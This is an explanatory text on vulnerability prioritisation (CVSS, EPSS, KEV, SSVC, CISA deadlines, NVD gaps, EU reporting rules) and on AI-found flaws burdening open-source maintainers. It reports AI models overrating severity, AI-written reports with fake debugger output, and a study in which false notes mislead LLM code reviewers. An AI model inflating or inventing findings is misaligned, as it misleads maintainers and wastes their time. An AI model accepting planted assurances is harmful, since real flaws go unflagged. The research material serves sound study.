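Once a person has confirmed a flaw, someone has to decide how soon to fix it and who needs to know. Security teams usually start with public scores and lists. These serve different purposes, and a team that confuses them can spend a week on a flaw that nobody will attack.

### Severity, likelihood and known attacks

CVSS, the 0-to-10 scale that Elastic's pipeline uses, measures how severe a flaw is in itself. Its base score combines how easy the flaw is to exploit with how much harm an attack would do. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and scores of 9.0 or above are critical.

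In version 3.1 of the scale, libmural's flaw gets about 3.9 points for ease, because a stranger can send the malicious image over the internet without an account or anyone's help. The rest of the score depends on a judgement about whether the attacker can do more than crash the program. If a crash is the only harm, it adds 3.6 points for a total of 7.5, which is rated high. If the attacker can run their own code, the harm adds 5.9 points for a total of 9.8, which is rated critical.

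The base score does not account for whether anyone is attacking the flaw or what the software does for the organisation that runs it. CVSS has extra metrics for both. When nobody fills them in, version 4.0 uses their worst-case values, according to the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* specification from FIRST, the non-profit that owns the scale. According to NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics*, the agency supplies only base scores, and its analysts assume the worst when a vendor withholds details, so a flaw gets a 10 if the vendor reveals nothing about it. The same page also states that CVSS "is not a measure of risk".

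A team that fixes everything scoring 7.0 or more may have to handle over half of all published CVEs, although attackers exploit only a small fraction of them. That estimate comes from *EPSS V5 Is Here* by Empirical Security, which has an interest in the point because it builds the main alternative, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS). EPSS gives the probability that attackers will exploit a published CVE within 30 days. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center, a machine-learning model calculates this probability from about 1,400 signals, including exploit code and threat reports, and updates it daily. On Empirical Security's own test, where random guessing scores about 0.025 and a perfect ranking scores 1, the version planned for June 2026 scored 0.633, up from 0.514.

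EPSS can't score a flaw that has no public CVE entry, so it can't help with libmural during the embargo or with flaws in a company's private code, which usually don't get one. It also predicts attacks anywhere in the world, and a particular company may be a much more or less attractive target than average.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) maintains the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, which lists flaws that attackers have already exploited. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* gives three conditions for an entry: a CVE identifier, reliable evidence of exploitation, and a clear remedy such as an update. A listed flaw is urgent for anyone exposed to it, but a flaw may also be under attack without being listed, either because nobody has noticed the attacks or because there is no remedy yet.

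Even among the listed flaws, organisations fully fixed only 26 per cent in 2025, down from 38 per cent the year before, according to Verizon figures in CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*.

### One flaw in two organisations

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces the score with a decision tree. In the version that CISA (2022) published, the tree has four outcomes, which also settle how far up the organisation the decision goes:

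| Outcome | Who gets involved | When to fix |
|---|---|---|
| Track | Nobody beyond the usual team | At the normal update |
| Track* | The usual team, watching more closely for changes | At the normal update |
| Attend | Supervisors | Sooner than normal |
| Act | Supervisors and leadership | As soon as possible |

Suppose attackers have started exploiting libmural's flaw. The photo-sharing site runs the library, and so does a federal parks agency whose website lets visitors upload pictures for an annual contest.

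The first three inputs concern the flaw, so both organisations give the same answers. Exploitation can be "none", "public proof of concept" or "active", and here it is active. The second input is whether attackers can reliably automate the whole attack, from finding targets to triggering the flaw. The answer is "no" because one effective barrier is enough to rule this out, and websites don't show which library decodes their images. Technical impact is "total" because the attacker can take control of the program.

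The other two inputs depend on who uses the software. Mission prevalence measures whether the organisation's essential functions rely on it, and public well-being covers the harm people could suffer, from financial ruin to deaths. The tree combines the two inputs into one value, which is high if the software directly provides an essential function or the harm would be irreversible, low if both inputs are "minimal", and medium otherwise. The value is high for the photo site, which can't operate without decoding images, and low for the parks agency, which can manage without a contest.

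With those answers fixed, the outcome changes as news about the flaw comes in:

| | No known exploit | Public proof of concept | Active attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo site | Track* | Attend | Act |
| Parks agency | Track | Track | Track |

The response in the first column seems too slow for a site that decodes strangers' files all day. The exploitation input records what people know at the time and doesn't predict future exploitation, so the photo site could wait for its normal update while an attacker works out the flaw from the published fix.

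The parks agency's result is also questionable because the tree accounts only for the contest software's purpose, and attackers who control the contest server might use it to reach more important systems. In SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*, Kevin Greene of the security company BeyondTrust makes a related objection to CISA's newer scheme. In his view, a flaw's urgency depends on whether the affected component leads to privileged accounts.

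### CISA's new deadlines

In June 2026 CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to use a simpler scheme. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) drops the questions about mission and well-being and uses four others: whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue, whether the public can reach the affected machine, whether attackers can automate the attack, and whether the attack gives them total control.

CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists the deadline for each of the 16 combinations. If CISA has added libmural's flaw to the catalogue, the parks agency now has three days to fix the contest server and must check whether attackers have broken in. Under the 2022 tree, it could have waited for the normal update. The current deadline would be 14 days if outsiders couldn't reach the server.

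The three-day limit is only realistic if few flaws fall under it. CISA told reporters that at one large agency, 1 per cent of flaws did, while 60 per cent could wait for the next system upgrade. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV catalogue, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent. In a LinkedIn post quoted by CyberScoop, he doubted that more than a hundred agencies could meet them. The rules will also affect private companies that sell cloud services to the government, because FedRAMP (2026), the programme that authorises those services, requires matching rules by 7 December 2026.

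### Which inputs can a machine supply?

A program can look up the answers to three of the directive's four questions, because CISA publishes them for every CVE. The agency itself has to determine whether the public can reach the machine. A network scan helps, but it may find the photo site's upload service and miss the thumbnail server behind it, which also receives strangers' images.

The mission and well-being questions in the older tree are even harder to automate. Libmural's code contains no information about which user depends on it and which needs it for a contest. A model can read an inventory or a continuity plan, as Cloudflare's agents read the company's wiki, but someone must first decide which functions are essential and write that down.

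A newly discovered flaw has no public entry, so a model or a person must also judge how easily attackers could automate the attack and how much control they would gain. CISA's guide offers no "unknown" option for these inputs, so the analyst has to make the most reasonable assumption based on past experience. A model that tends to assume the worst will make the flaw look more urgent.

### Gaps in the National Vulnerability Database

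Many security tools get their severity scores and lists of affected products from NIST's National Vulnerability Database. Submissions to the database grew by 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025. NIST added details to nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45 per cent more than in any earlier year, but couldn't clear its backlog.

Since 15 April 2026, NIST has given priority in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) to flaws in the KEV catalogue, in software the federal government uses, and in software that a presidential order defines as critical (Particle.news, *NIST Limits NVD CVE Enrichment to KEV, Federal Use and Critical Software*). It aims to process flaws in the KEV catalogue within one working day. It moved unprocessed entries from before March 2026 to "Not Scheduled". Users can request a particular entry by email, but nobody knows how quickly NIST will respond, according to Help Net Security's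 *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026).

These gaps can cause teams to miss flaws. A scanner that matches installed software against NIST's product lists can't connect a flaw to a program if the flaw's list is empty. It then reports nothing, just as it would for a safe program. Tenable, which sells a scanner that it says doesn't depend on the database, calls the change bad news for organisations that rely on it. A missing score can also hide a flaw if a tool treats the blank as zero and ranks the flaw last, so a team should check how its tools handle incomplete entries.

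NIST has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the organisation that submitted the CVE has provided one, which it says avoids duplicated effort. But the submitter is often the software's supplier, and a second score could help users notice when the supplier's was doubtful. A small test by Feng and colleagues showed that published human scores do disagree. Users can still request a second score, but they now have to suspect a problem first.

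### Do AI systems rate flaws too highly?

In its May 2026 update on Project Glasswing, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found 23,019 suspected flaws in open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Human reviewers at six security firms, and in a few cases at Anthropic, assessed 1,752 of these. They confirmed 1,587 as real and 1,094 as high or critical. The model's severity rating therefore held for 62.4 per cent of the assessed findings, or 69 per cent of the real ones.

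This sample contains only findings that the model had rated high or critical, so human reviewers could catch ratings that were too high but not flaws wrongly rated below those bands. That makes the model look biased towards high ratings even if it isn't. Suppose 250 of 1,000 real flaws should be rated high. The model rates 250 flaws high, but 75 of those should be lower, and it underrates 75 others that should be high. It rates the right number of flaws high, but reviewers who check only those flaws will confirm 70 per cent of the ratings and see none of the underrated flaws.

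*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) used Anthropic's public ledger of disclosed findings to compare Claude's severity ratings with those of maintainers in September. Among findings that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way. Maintainers therefore agreed with at most 56 per cent of Claude's high or critical ratings, and with fewer if they gave either rating to any finding that Claude had rated lower.

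In May the model had rated only 27 per cent of its findings as serious, so the 91.5 per cent doesn't mean that it calls nearly everything serious. Such ratings are far more common in the ledger, presumably because people checked the most alarming findings first, so this comparison has much the same bias as Anthropic's. The comparison also leaves out any finding that a maintainer hasn't rated, and maintainers who answer may differ from those who don't. Some may play down flaws in their own software, but they also know better than an outside reviewer how people use it.

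Garrity suspects the model worked from a generic prompt and points out that the ledger doesn't include the individual CVSS answers. Without them, nobody can tell whether Claude and the maintainers disagree about the harm, the difficulty of the attack or something else.

The model probably overrates flaws, since Feng and colleagues found the same tendency in other models on reports of every severity. But neither set of Glasswing figures shows by how much. People would need to rate a random sample from all four bands, without seeing the model's answers, to measure this.

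### What inflated ratings do to the queue

Suppose 92 of 100 findings go into the urgent queue, only 50 of those are urgent, and a team fixes ten a week in no particular order. An urgent flaw then waits more than four and a half weeks on average, because the team spends nearly half its time on flaws that could have waited. If the queue contained only the 50 urgent flaws, the average wait would be about two and a half weeks.

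A decision tree doesn't prevent this, because a model can inflate the inputs instead of the score. For example, a flaw might be under active attack that attackers can't automate, in an organisation where the combined mission and well-being value is medium. If the model rates the attacker's control as total when it is only partial, the outcome rises from Track to Attend and the flaw goes to a supervisor. Under the new federal directive, the same mistake about a KEV-listed flaw on a public server shortens the deadline from 14 days to three and adds a forensic check.

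Maintainers can also lose time if an inflated rating sets the deadline, because Anthropic's new deadline is 15 days shorter for high and critical flaws than for the rest.

### When the law sets the clock

Manufacturers that sell software or connected devices in the European Union must report flaws that attackers are exploiting by a legal deadline. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) confirms that this duty took effect on 11 September 2026, more than a year before most of the act's other requirements.

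The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page lists three reports that a manufacturer must submit about an actively exploited vulnerability. The early warning is due within 24 hours of the manufacturer becoming aware of the vulnerability, and the full notification within 72 hours. The final report is due no later than 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure becomes available. The act imposes a similar duty for severe security incidents, but the final report is due within a month.

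In the libmural example, the printer manufacturer built the library into its firmware four years ago. At 6 p.m. on a Friday, a customer emails the manufacturer evidence that attackers broke into the customer's printers with a malicious image. If the manufacturer becomes aware of the attack at that moment, the early warning is due by 6 p.m. on Saturday and the full notification by 6 p.m. on Monday, whether or not a fix exists. If it releases a fix on 1 October, the final report is due by 15 October.

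Even after support for a product such as a printer ends, the manufacturer must report exploited flaws in it, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. Jones Day (2026), another law firm, notes that the duty also covers products already on the market. The manufacturer doesn't have to search its old products for exploited flaws. The reporting period starts when it learns of one, and a customer complaint or a news story can be enough to make it aware.

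The company files a single report through an EU platform. The report goes to the national incident response team in the country where the company has its main establishment and normally to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, at the same time. The national team passes the report to its counterparts in other countries where the product is on sale, but can delay this in exceptional cases for good security reasons. The first notification doesn't have to be complete. The Commission expects manufacturers to update it as their investigation advances, according to guidance quoted by TechTarget.

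This reporting duty depends on whether a flaw is being exploited, not on its severity score. If a company's AI detector finds a critical flaw and the company fixes it before anyone exploits it, there is nothing to report, but the company must report a medium-severity flaw under attack to the authorities within a day. A queue sorted by CVSS score could leave the medium-severity flaw unread for a week. Companies therefore need a separate rule that sends any sign of exploitation straight to a person who can file a report, including at weekends.

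That rule has to apply before any automated filtering. If an AI agent reads the printer customer's email first and closes it as a duplicate of the public libmural flaw, it may identify the flaw correctly but discard the evidence of an attack. The company should decide in advance who judges when it has become aware, because it may not be able to claim it was unaware on the grounds that only its software had read the email.

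## What happens when AI findings reach open-source maintainers?

An open-source project usually can't hire more people when its vulnerability reports double. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the file-transfer tool curl, said at a conference in February 2026 that the median project has one maintainer, often working in their spare time (Brockmeier, 2026, *Open source security in spite of AI*). AI systems can now produce findings much faster than these maintainers can check and fix them.

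### From 37,966 findings to 629 patches

The most detailed public figures come from Project Glasswing, the Anthropic programme that gave Cloudflare access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself and publishes how many findings reach each stage. The May totals below come from Anthropic's May update and from Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The November totals come from the same dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

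| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Findings before any human check | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by people | 1,752 (only those the model rated high or critical) | 6,376 (all severities) |
| Share of reviewed findings judged valid | 90.6% | 94.2% |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |

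In May, 530 of the reported flaws were high or critical in severity, and maintainers had patched 75 of them. Anthropic said the number was low because the 90-day disclosure period had barely begun, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and many maintainers were overloaded.

The first reason no longer applies to those reports, because by 2 November all 1,596 were more than five months old. Even if all 629 patches had fixed flaws in those reports, about 60 per cent of the reports would still be open. Duplicates and unannounced fixes would lower that share, but some of the patches probably belong to newer reports, which would raise it. Between the two dates, maintainers received more than six new reports for every flaw they patched.

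Anthropic also said in May that high- or critical-severity flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That average can only include flaws that had already been patched, though, and most hadn't.

Companies repairing their own code are much faster than open-source maintainers. Customers of Claude Security, a scanning product Anthropic sells to businesses, used it to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference to companies fixing their own software, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. Mozilla had the same advantage, with its own pipeline and paid engineers. According to CNCF, many projects are already stuck at triage, and Kubernetes, which has a more developed process than most, is starting to get stuck at writing and releasing fixes as well.

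### Why some maintainers want unchecked reports

Anthropic has engaged six outside security firms to check findings before they reach a maintainer. A firm reproduces the flaw, assesses its severity and writes the report. Someone also checks whether a fix already exists. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, reports are labelled as AI findings and include a suggested patch if the tools produced one. Anthropic also commits to contacting a project and trying to agree on a pace before sending it many findings.

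Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down because they need more time to design patches. Others have asked for findings that nobody has reviewed. Anthropic doesn't explain the second request, but a maintainer who will reproduce the flaw anyway may not want to wait months for human review. Anthropic describes that review as the slowest step in getting findings out, and the firms rejected only 367 of the 6,376 findings they reviewed, about one in seventeen. A project with its own security team can probably also judge a finding faster than an outsider who has never seen the code. Someone who maintains a library alone at weekends benefits more from getting well-prepared reports at a slower pace.

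In May, Anthropic said that maintainers had requested the reports that skipped outside review. The dashboard now lists such requests as only one reason for skipping it, and warns that these reports may contain false positives. The 3,225 reports make up 63 per cent of everything reported, and Anthropic doesn't publish how many of them maintainers requested. Its policy says that a human researcher has generally reviewed and confirmed each reported finding, which could still be true if Anthropic's own staff check the reports that outside firms don't.

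Maintainers also received reports of some flaws more than once. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the total number of reports fell between October and November mainly because many reported findings turned out to duplicate Anthropic's other findings.

### Does Anthropic's ledger contradict its true-positive rate?

Anthropic calls the share of reviewed findings that prove valid the true-positive rate. In September, when the claimed rate was 91.4 per cent, Garrity compared it with Anthropic's public ledger. The ledger lists findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, and it hides the details until the disclosure period ends. Of 26,153 findings at the time, 2,736 were in the ledger:

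| Status | Entries |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 202 |
| Withdrawn | 245 |
| Duplicate | 2 |
| Reported, no confirmed fix | 2,096 |
| Not yet reported | 191 |

Garrity doubts the 91.4 per cent figure because withdrawn and duplicate entries outnumber fixed ones. He works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data and so competes for attention with free sources like this one. However, anyone can check his argument against the counts.

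The argument is weak. Withdrawals are 9 per cent of the ledger, so even if every one were a false alarm, the other 91 per cent could still be real. Only 449 entries had reached an outcome, and fewer than half of those were fixes. That is to be expected early on, because Anthropic can withdraw a finding immediately, while a maintainer may need months to fix one. A withdrawal also isn't always a false alarm, since Anthropic withdraws an entry if someone else had already reported the flaw or if an edit to the details requires a new entry.

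The comparison between fixes and withdrawals also depends on which of Anthropic's numbers is right. Garrity noticed that the dashboard listed 421 patched flaws while the ledger listed 202. If the dashboard was correct, fixes easily outnumbered withdrawals. He suspects that AI helped compile the ledger and that nobody reviewed it properly. The mismatch is a good reason to distrust the ledger, but his argument relies on its figure.

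The error rate before the firms' check could also be higher than 9 per cent. Findings that the firms reject presumably never enter the ledger, so the withdrawals may be mistakes that the firms missed. But many entries never went through the firms, and the ledger doesn't separate the two groups, so it can't be used to confirm or refute the true-positive rate.

A better objection is that the rate doesn't measure what maintainers care about. The firms count a finding as valid if the bug is real, even if someone has already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it because it falls outside the project's threat model. They also give priority to findings rated high or critical, so the rate may not hold for the 31,590 findings they haven't reviewed. Anthropic itself calls the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact, though a slow one.

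### curl gives up its bug bounty

curl transfers data over the internet, and Stenberg estimates that devices and programs around the world contain thirty billion copies of its library. The project ran a bug bounty from 2019, with rewards from $500 for a low-severity flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. Stenberg believes this is why every report claimed to be critical.

A May 2025 report described an attack on curl's HTTP/3 support and included a proof of concept and debugger output. The supposedly vulnerable function didn't exist in curl, and the debugger output was fake. Stenberg says he wasted far too much time on it. About one in six reports used to describe a real vulnerability, but by early 2026 he estimated that one in 20 or 30 did.

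Stenberg tried several ways to discourage bad reports. He asked reporters to declare on a form whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banning reporters didn't help much because they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming had some effect but didn't stop the reports. In one week of January the team received seven reports within sixteen hours, and none identified a vulnerability, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] January 16, 2026*. The bounty ended on 31 January.

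It is hard to say whether that worked. Reports fell in February, but curl had moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub at the same time, so some people may not have found the new address. curl went back to HackerOne in March, still without rewards, partly because GitHub emailed the full text of confidential reports and gave the team no way to publish the invalid ones. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*, recorded that by April curl was receiving reports at a little over twice the 2025 rate.

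Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, dates the start of "high quality chaos", a period of much better reports, to about March. He says that invented flaws have practically disappeared, although every report in recent months involved AI to some extent. A change in who was reporting may explain part of the improvement, since reporters no longer earned bounties. Better models are probably the larger cause, because reporters can now get a working proof of concept with a prompt or two.

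### Five Mythos findings and one vulnerability

In May 2026, Stenberg received a report on curl's source code from someone with access to Mythos Preview. It listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". Stenberg (2026) points out in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that the model itself had confirmed them. His team spent several hours reviewing the five and judged only one to be a vulnerability, of low severity. Three described behaviour that curl's documentation already explains, and one was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty bugs not classed as vulnerabilities, and Stenberg found barely any false alarms among them.

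He concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mostly marketing. One scan of curl is weak evidence for that. Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl in the previous eight to ten months, so the easy flaws were gone, as he acknowledges. But the scan didn't find all the remaining flaws. The next release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, including one that had been in the code for 25 years, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*.

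Anthropic's later work on curl included one excellent report. In September one of its researchers, using a new tool called OSS Scanner, reported a flaw that could let a malicious server run its own code on a computer uploading a file to it. The report included a complete environment for reproducing the attack. curl's team confirmed the flaw within hours, rated its severity high and brought the next release forward by two weeks.

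### Real bugs that aren't vulnerabilities

curl then signed up for regular scans with the same tool. On 5 November, a single email arrived with 45 claimed vulnerabilities, and Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's initial verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the 45 findings in the email, 41 (91 per cent) pointed to a real problem, and five (11 per cent) were vulnerabilities. Outside firms reviewing the email could have reported a true-positive rate of about 91 per cent, close to Anthropic's published figures, if they had counted real bugs that the maintainer doesn't consider security flaws. A maintainer who took that rate to be the share of vulnerabilities would have expected about 41 of them and found five.

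curl isn't a typical project. Its code is unusually well tested, and the team has recently raised its standard for what counts as even a low-severity vulnerability. Some of the 36 bugs might have qualified a year earlier. Still, ordinary bugs had made up about 43 per cent of the reports curl received earlier in 2026, compared with 80 per cent of this batch.

Many of these bugs occur only when a program combines curl's options in ways that no real program is likely to. Stenberg thinks treating them as vulnerabilities does little for users. Each time one receives a CVE identifier, security teams around the world also have to check their copies of curl.

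The completely wrong finding had the problem backwards. Its suggested patch would have created the vulnerability it warned about, so a maintainer who applied it without reading it would have made curl less safe. A few of the other patches were almost exactly right, but more often someone on the team had to read a very long report and write the fix. When Stenberg published his account, eleven of the 41 problems were still pending.

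### Closing the door for a month

By then the better reports had worn out curl's maintainers more than the bad ones had. The project accepted no vulnerability reports in July so that they could take a holiday. Since 26 October it has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly, and it keeps only high and critical ones private. More than 90 per cent of the reports in recent years were clearly below high severity.

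Reporting a flaw publicly lets other people help assess it and check the fix, but it also gives up the protection of an embargo. Stenberg accepts that loss for minor flaws because he sees no other way for the team to keep up.

Rejecting a report can also create work for maintainers. In December 2025 curl fixed a bug in how it checks a website's certificate, but declined to issue a CVE identifier because the attack required a local attacker and an address that isn't valid on the internet. The reporter appealed to MITRE, which asked curl for its reasons in February, May and June before settling the dispute in curl's favour. Stenberg won't refuse reports just because AI wrote them, since a real flaw endangers curl's users however someone found it.

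### Arguing with an AI through another AI

Adventures in Nodeland's *Triaging the AI Horde* (2026) describes how a maintainer of Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs outside the browser, handles 20 to 40 reports a week, almost all written by AI. The maintainer's own AI agent loads each report from HackerOne, and the two discuss it. The maintainer repeatedly challenges the agent's conclusion, whatever it is, until the agent can write a long explanation of why the report falls outside the project's threat model. The explanation is long because its reader is usually another AI. Less often, the agent convinces the maintainer that the flaw is real.

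The maintainer says they can't ignore the report because some reporters and their AIs escalate until they get an answer. But the reporter can keep arguing with almost no effort, while a person has to supervise the maintainer's side.

The maintainer now demands much stronger evidence, having accepted reports too easily in the past. The account gives no figures for how many real flaws the maintainer might be rejecting as a result. Reports with a recognisable human behind them get more attention, which is understandable when time is short, but a report that sounds machine-written could just as well describe an important flaw.

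### What a report should contain

CNCF's guidance tries to move this work back to the person who files the report. Before filing, the reporter should:

- read the project's threat model and drop anything it rules out
- test a proof of concept that attacks the real software and shows a vulnerability, not just a bug
- suggest a fix and test that it works
- review all of this personally, then stay available for questions

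Reports without a proof of concept get low priority. If the threat model seems wrong, CNCF wants the reporter to start a discussion instead of filing a vulnerability report. It also asks reporters not to automate filing, and to say when a flaw is minor or may not be exploitable. CNCF has seen proofs of concept that don't compile and people reporting the same flaw twice.

Stenberg asks for much the same things, plus the earliest affected version and an opening paragraph written by a human. He regards the paragraph as a test of the reporter, because someone who can't explain the flaw and its harm in a few sentences doesn't understand it well enough to report it.

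A working proof of concept used to be the hardest of these requirements to meet, so it kept out many weak reports, but it no longer does. All 45 findings in curl's November email came with one, and 40 still weren't vulnerabilities. A proof of concept can show that curl misbehaves, but someone who knows how people use curl has to decide whether that helps an attacker. The threat model and documentation on CNCF's list are now more useful than the proof of concept. Reading curl's documentation properly would have ruled out three of the five Mythos findings.

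### Who pays for the checking?

| Arrangement | Who checks first | What is left for the maintainer |
|---|---|---|
| Bug bounty open to anyone | The maintainer | All the checking, the fix and the reward |
| Glasswing with outside review | Security firms engaged by Anthropic | Deciding whether the bug matters, then fixing it |
| Glasswing without outside review | Often the maintainer | Most of the checking and the fix |
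| CNCF's guidance | The reporter | Confirming the report and fixing the flaw |
| curl's public reports | Anyone who volunteers | Whatever the volunteers don't do |

CNCF estimates that a report can take hours or days to evaluate. If each of curl's 45 findings had taken only one hour, the team would have spent nine hours evaluating reports for each vulnerability it confirmed, before fixing anything. CNCF's arrangement is the fairest to maintainers, but they can't enforce it without opening the report, which takes some of the time the arrangement was supposed to save.

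Outside review leaves maintainers the least work per report, although the firms can't take over the decision that curl's team had to make 45 times. Review also delays fixes, which leaves users exposed for longer. Garrity found 18 cases in which a project had patched the flaw before Anthropic reported it.

CNCF asks companies that depend on open-source software to pay for professional triage or lend projects their own experts. Anthropic has partnered with Alpha-Omega, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation, to help maintainers process reports. Some companies already pay directly for help with vulnerabilities. During curl's month off, customers with a support contract could still get this help, while everyone else had to wait until August.

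## Why do automated reviewers accept each other's mistakes?

Several automated reviewers may agree on a verdict before a finding reaches a maintainer or is dropped without a person seeing it. Some of their shared mistakes are correlated failures, in which two models separately misjudge the same difficult code. But a later reviewer often reads what an earlier one wrote, and can then repeat a mistake it wouldn't have made alone.

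libmural's validator, for example, found a 10,000-pixel limit that exists only in the command-line tool. Suppose it had written in its notes that the library checks the width before multiplying. A reviewer that took this as fact would have no reason to look at the multiplication again.

*Trusting the Tool*, an October 2026 preprint by Liu and Gao, measures this effect by giving language models true and false notes about the same code and comparing the verdicts.

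### The same code with different notes

The code comes from PrimeVul, a public dataset of flaws that developers fixed in C and C++ projects. For each fix, it contains the vulnerable and patched versions of a function. A model that can detect the flaw should flag the vulnerable version and clear the patched one, so a model that flags everything gets only half the answers right.

The main set has 187 pairs from 60 projects, with flaws such as out-of-bounds access and division by zero. The study also includes three other sets, for a total of 916 pairs and 16,572 audits. Liu and Gao used eleven model configurations from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI. A configuration is a model with a particular setting, such as extended reasoning on or off.

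They wrote their own static analyser because they needed to know which notes were true. For each risky operation, it lists the conditions that always hold when the program reaches it, and any concerns about what the function leaves unchecked. For `print_month`, the program that prints the name of a month, it would list the concern that nothing in the function limits `m`. This concern is true even though the caller checks `m`, and they warn the model in the prompt that the analyser doesn't look at callers.

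Each function then went to the models without notes and with up to four different sets of notes. The two kinds of false note each applied to only one version of a pair, which makes six conditions in all:

| Notes | Versions | Content |
|---|---|---|
| None | Both | Only the code |
| All true notes | Both | Everything the analyser reports |
| Relevant true notes | Both | Only operations that the fix affects |
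| Irrelevant true notes | Both | Only concerns about other operations |
| False assurance | Vulnerable | An invented guarantee that the missing check exists |
| False alarm | Patched | An invented concern that an existing check is missing or doesn't work |

One pair comes from gpac, a multimedia program. The vulnerable function uses a number called `pps_id` to access memory without first rejecting negative values. The false assurance reads "pps_id >= 0 is checked before this access (line 12)". Line 12 contains only `return -1;`, so a model could refute the assurance by reading that line.

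The fix adds the test for negative values to line 11. To make a false alarm, Liu and Gao took the concern the fix had resolved, attached it to the patched function and deleted the true note about the new check. For gpac, an illustrative alarm would be "pps_id may be negative at this access."

### False assurances misled the models, but false alarms didn't

True notes barely helped. Accuracy rose by 2 percentage points when the models got all of them, with a confidence interval from a 3-point loss to a 7-point gain. It rose by 4 to 6 points when they got only the relevant ones, which could also be chance. These comparisons covered only two or three DeepSeek configurations. The effect may be small because the models seldom misread the structure of code. In a preliminary test on short Python programs, all 337 of deepseek-chat's checkable claims about program structure were correct.

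To isolate the effect of false notes, Liu and Gao compared them with true notes about the same operations. On 83 vulnerable functions, deepseek-chat's detection rate fell from 75 per cent with true notes to 64 per cent with false assurances. With the false assurances, it missed ten flaws it had found with the true notes and found one it had missed with them. Four of the seven models they tested later also had significant drops, of 13 to 19 percentage points.

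False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any configuration. On 67 patched functions, deepseek-chat correctly cleared 67 per cent with true notes that listed the function's check, and 79 per cent with false alarms that said the check was missing. The false alarms prompted the model to look for the check and find it.

The models' written answers show the same difference. Deepseek-chat disputed false alarms in 80 per cent of its answers and false assurances in 28 per cent, according to an automatic count that misses some disputes. Two AI annotators estimated that the DeepSeek models rejected 70 to 81 per cent of false alarms and 43 to 50 per cent of false assurances. The models often repeated an assurance as fact and moved on to other code, much as people with automation bias accept a system's verdict without checking it.

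The false assurance may cause only part of the drop in detection. On a vulnerable function, the true notes warn about the missing check, and the false assurance replaces that warning. When Liu and Gao later removed every guarantee from the notes, deepseek-chat's detection did not recover, which suggests that losing the warning also lowered detection. The distinction matters little for a pipeline, because an early layer that wrongly clears code also fails to warn about it.

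### Can the models refute a false assurance?

The models may have accepted false assurances simply because these are harder to disprove than false alarms. A model can refute an alarm about a missing check just by finding the check, whereas refuting an assurance requires establishing that the check doesn't exist.

To test this, Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat to check each claim against the code as a separate task. It refuted 76 per cent of the false assurances and 79 per cent of the false alarms. So it could usually recognise a false assurance, but often didn't check during an ordinary audit. Difficulty still played some part, since among 57 pairs it refuted every false claim for 48 of the patched functions but only 36 of the vulnerable ones.

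In the same test, the model also wrongly refuted 45 per cent of the true concerns, compared with 2 per cent of the true guarantees. It seems to doubt alarms in general, so it rejects false ones but also dismisses real problems. Li and colleagues saw some of this harm when they let GPT-5.5 overrule the static analyser in EVIDENT, their filter for kernel warnings. GPT-5.5 dismissed four of the 40 real bugs, all of which the analyser had kept. In three of those cases, it made mistakes about how C handles integers.

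### Measuring the pull of a false note

Accuracy can hide how strongly a model follows its notes. Given relevant true notes, Alibaba's qwen-plus called 77 per cent of functions vulnerable. A false alarm can't push such a model much further, and it may still flag most vulnerable functions after a false assurance. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim:

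assurance shift = P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes), on vulnerable functions

alarm shift = P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes), on patched functions

asymmetry = assurance shift − alarm shift

Suppose a model calls 20 of 100 vulnerable functions safe with true notes and 32 with false assurances, so the assurance shift is 0.12. Suppose it also calls 50 of 100 patched functions vulnerable with true notes and 45 with false alarms, so the alarm shift is −0.05. The asymmetry is then 0.12 − (−0.05) = 0.17. It would be zero if both kinds of false note shifted the model's answers equally.

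Surrounding text can sway AI code reviewers more generally. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) found this with all eight models they tested. The text mainly changed how willing a model was to flag code at all. An asymmetry well above zero would mean that this shift in willingness isn't the whole explanation.

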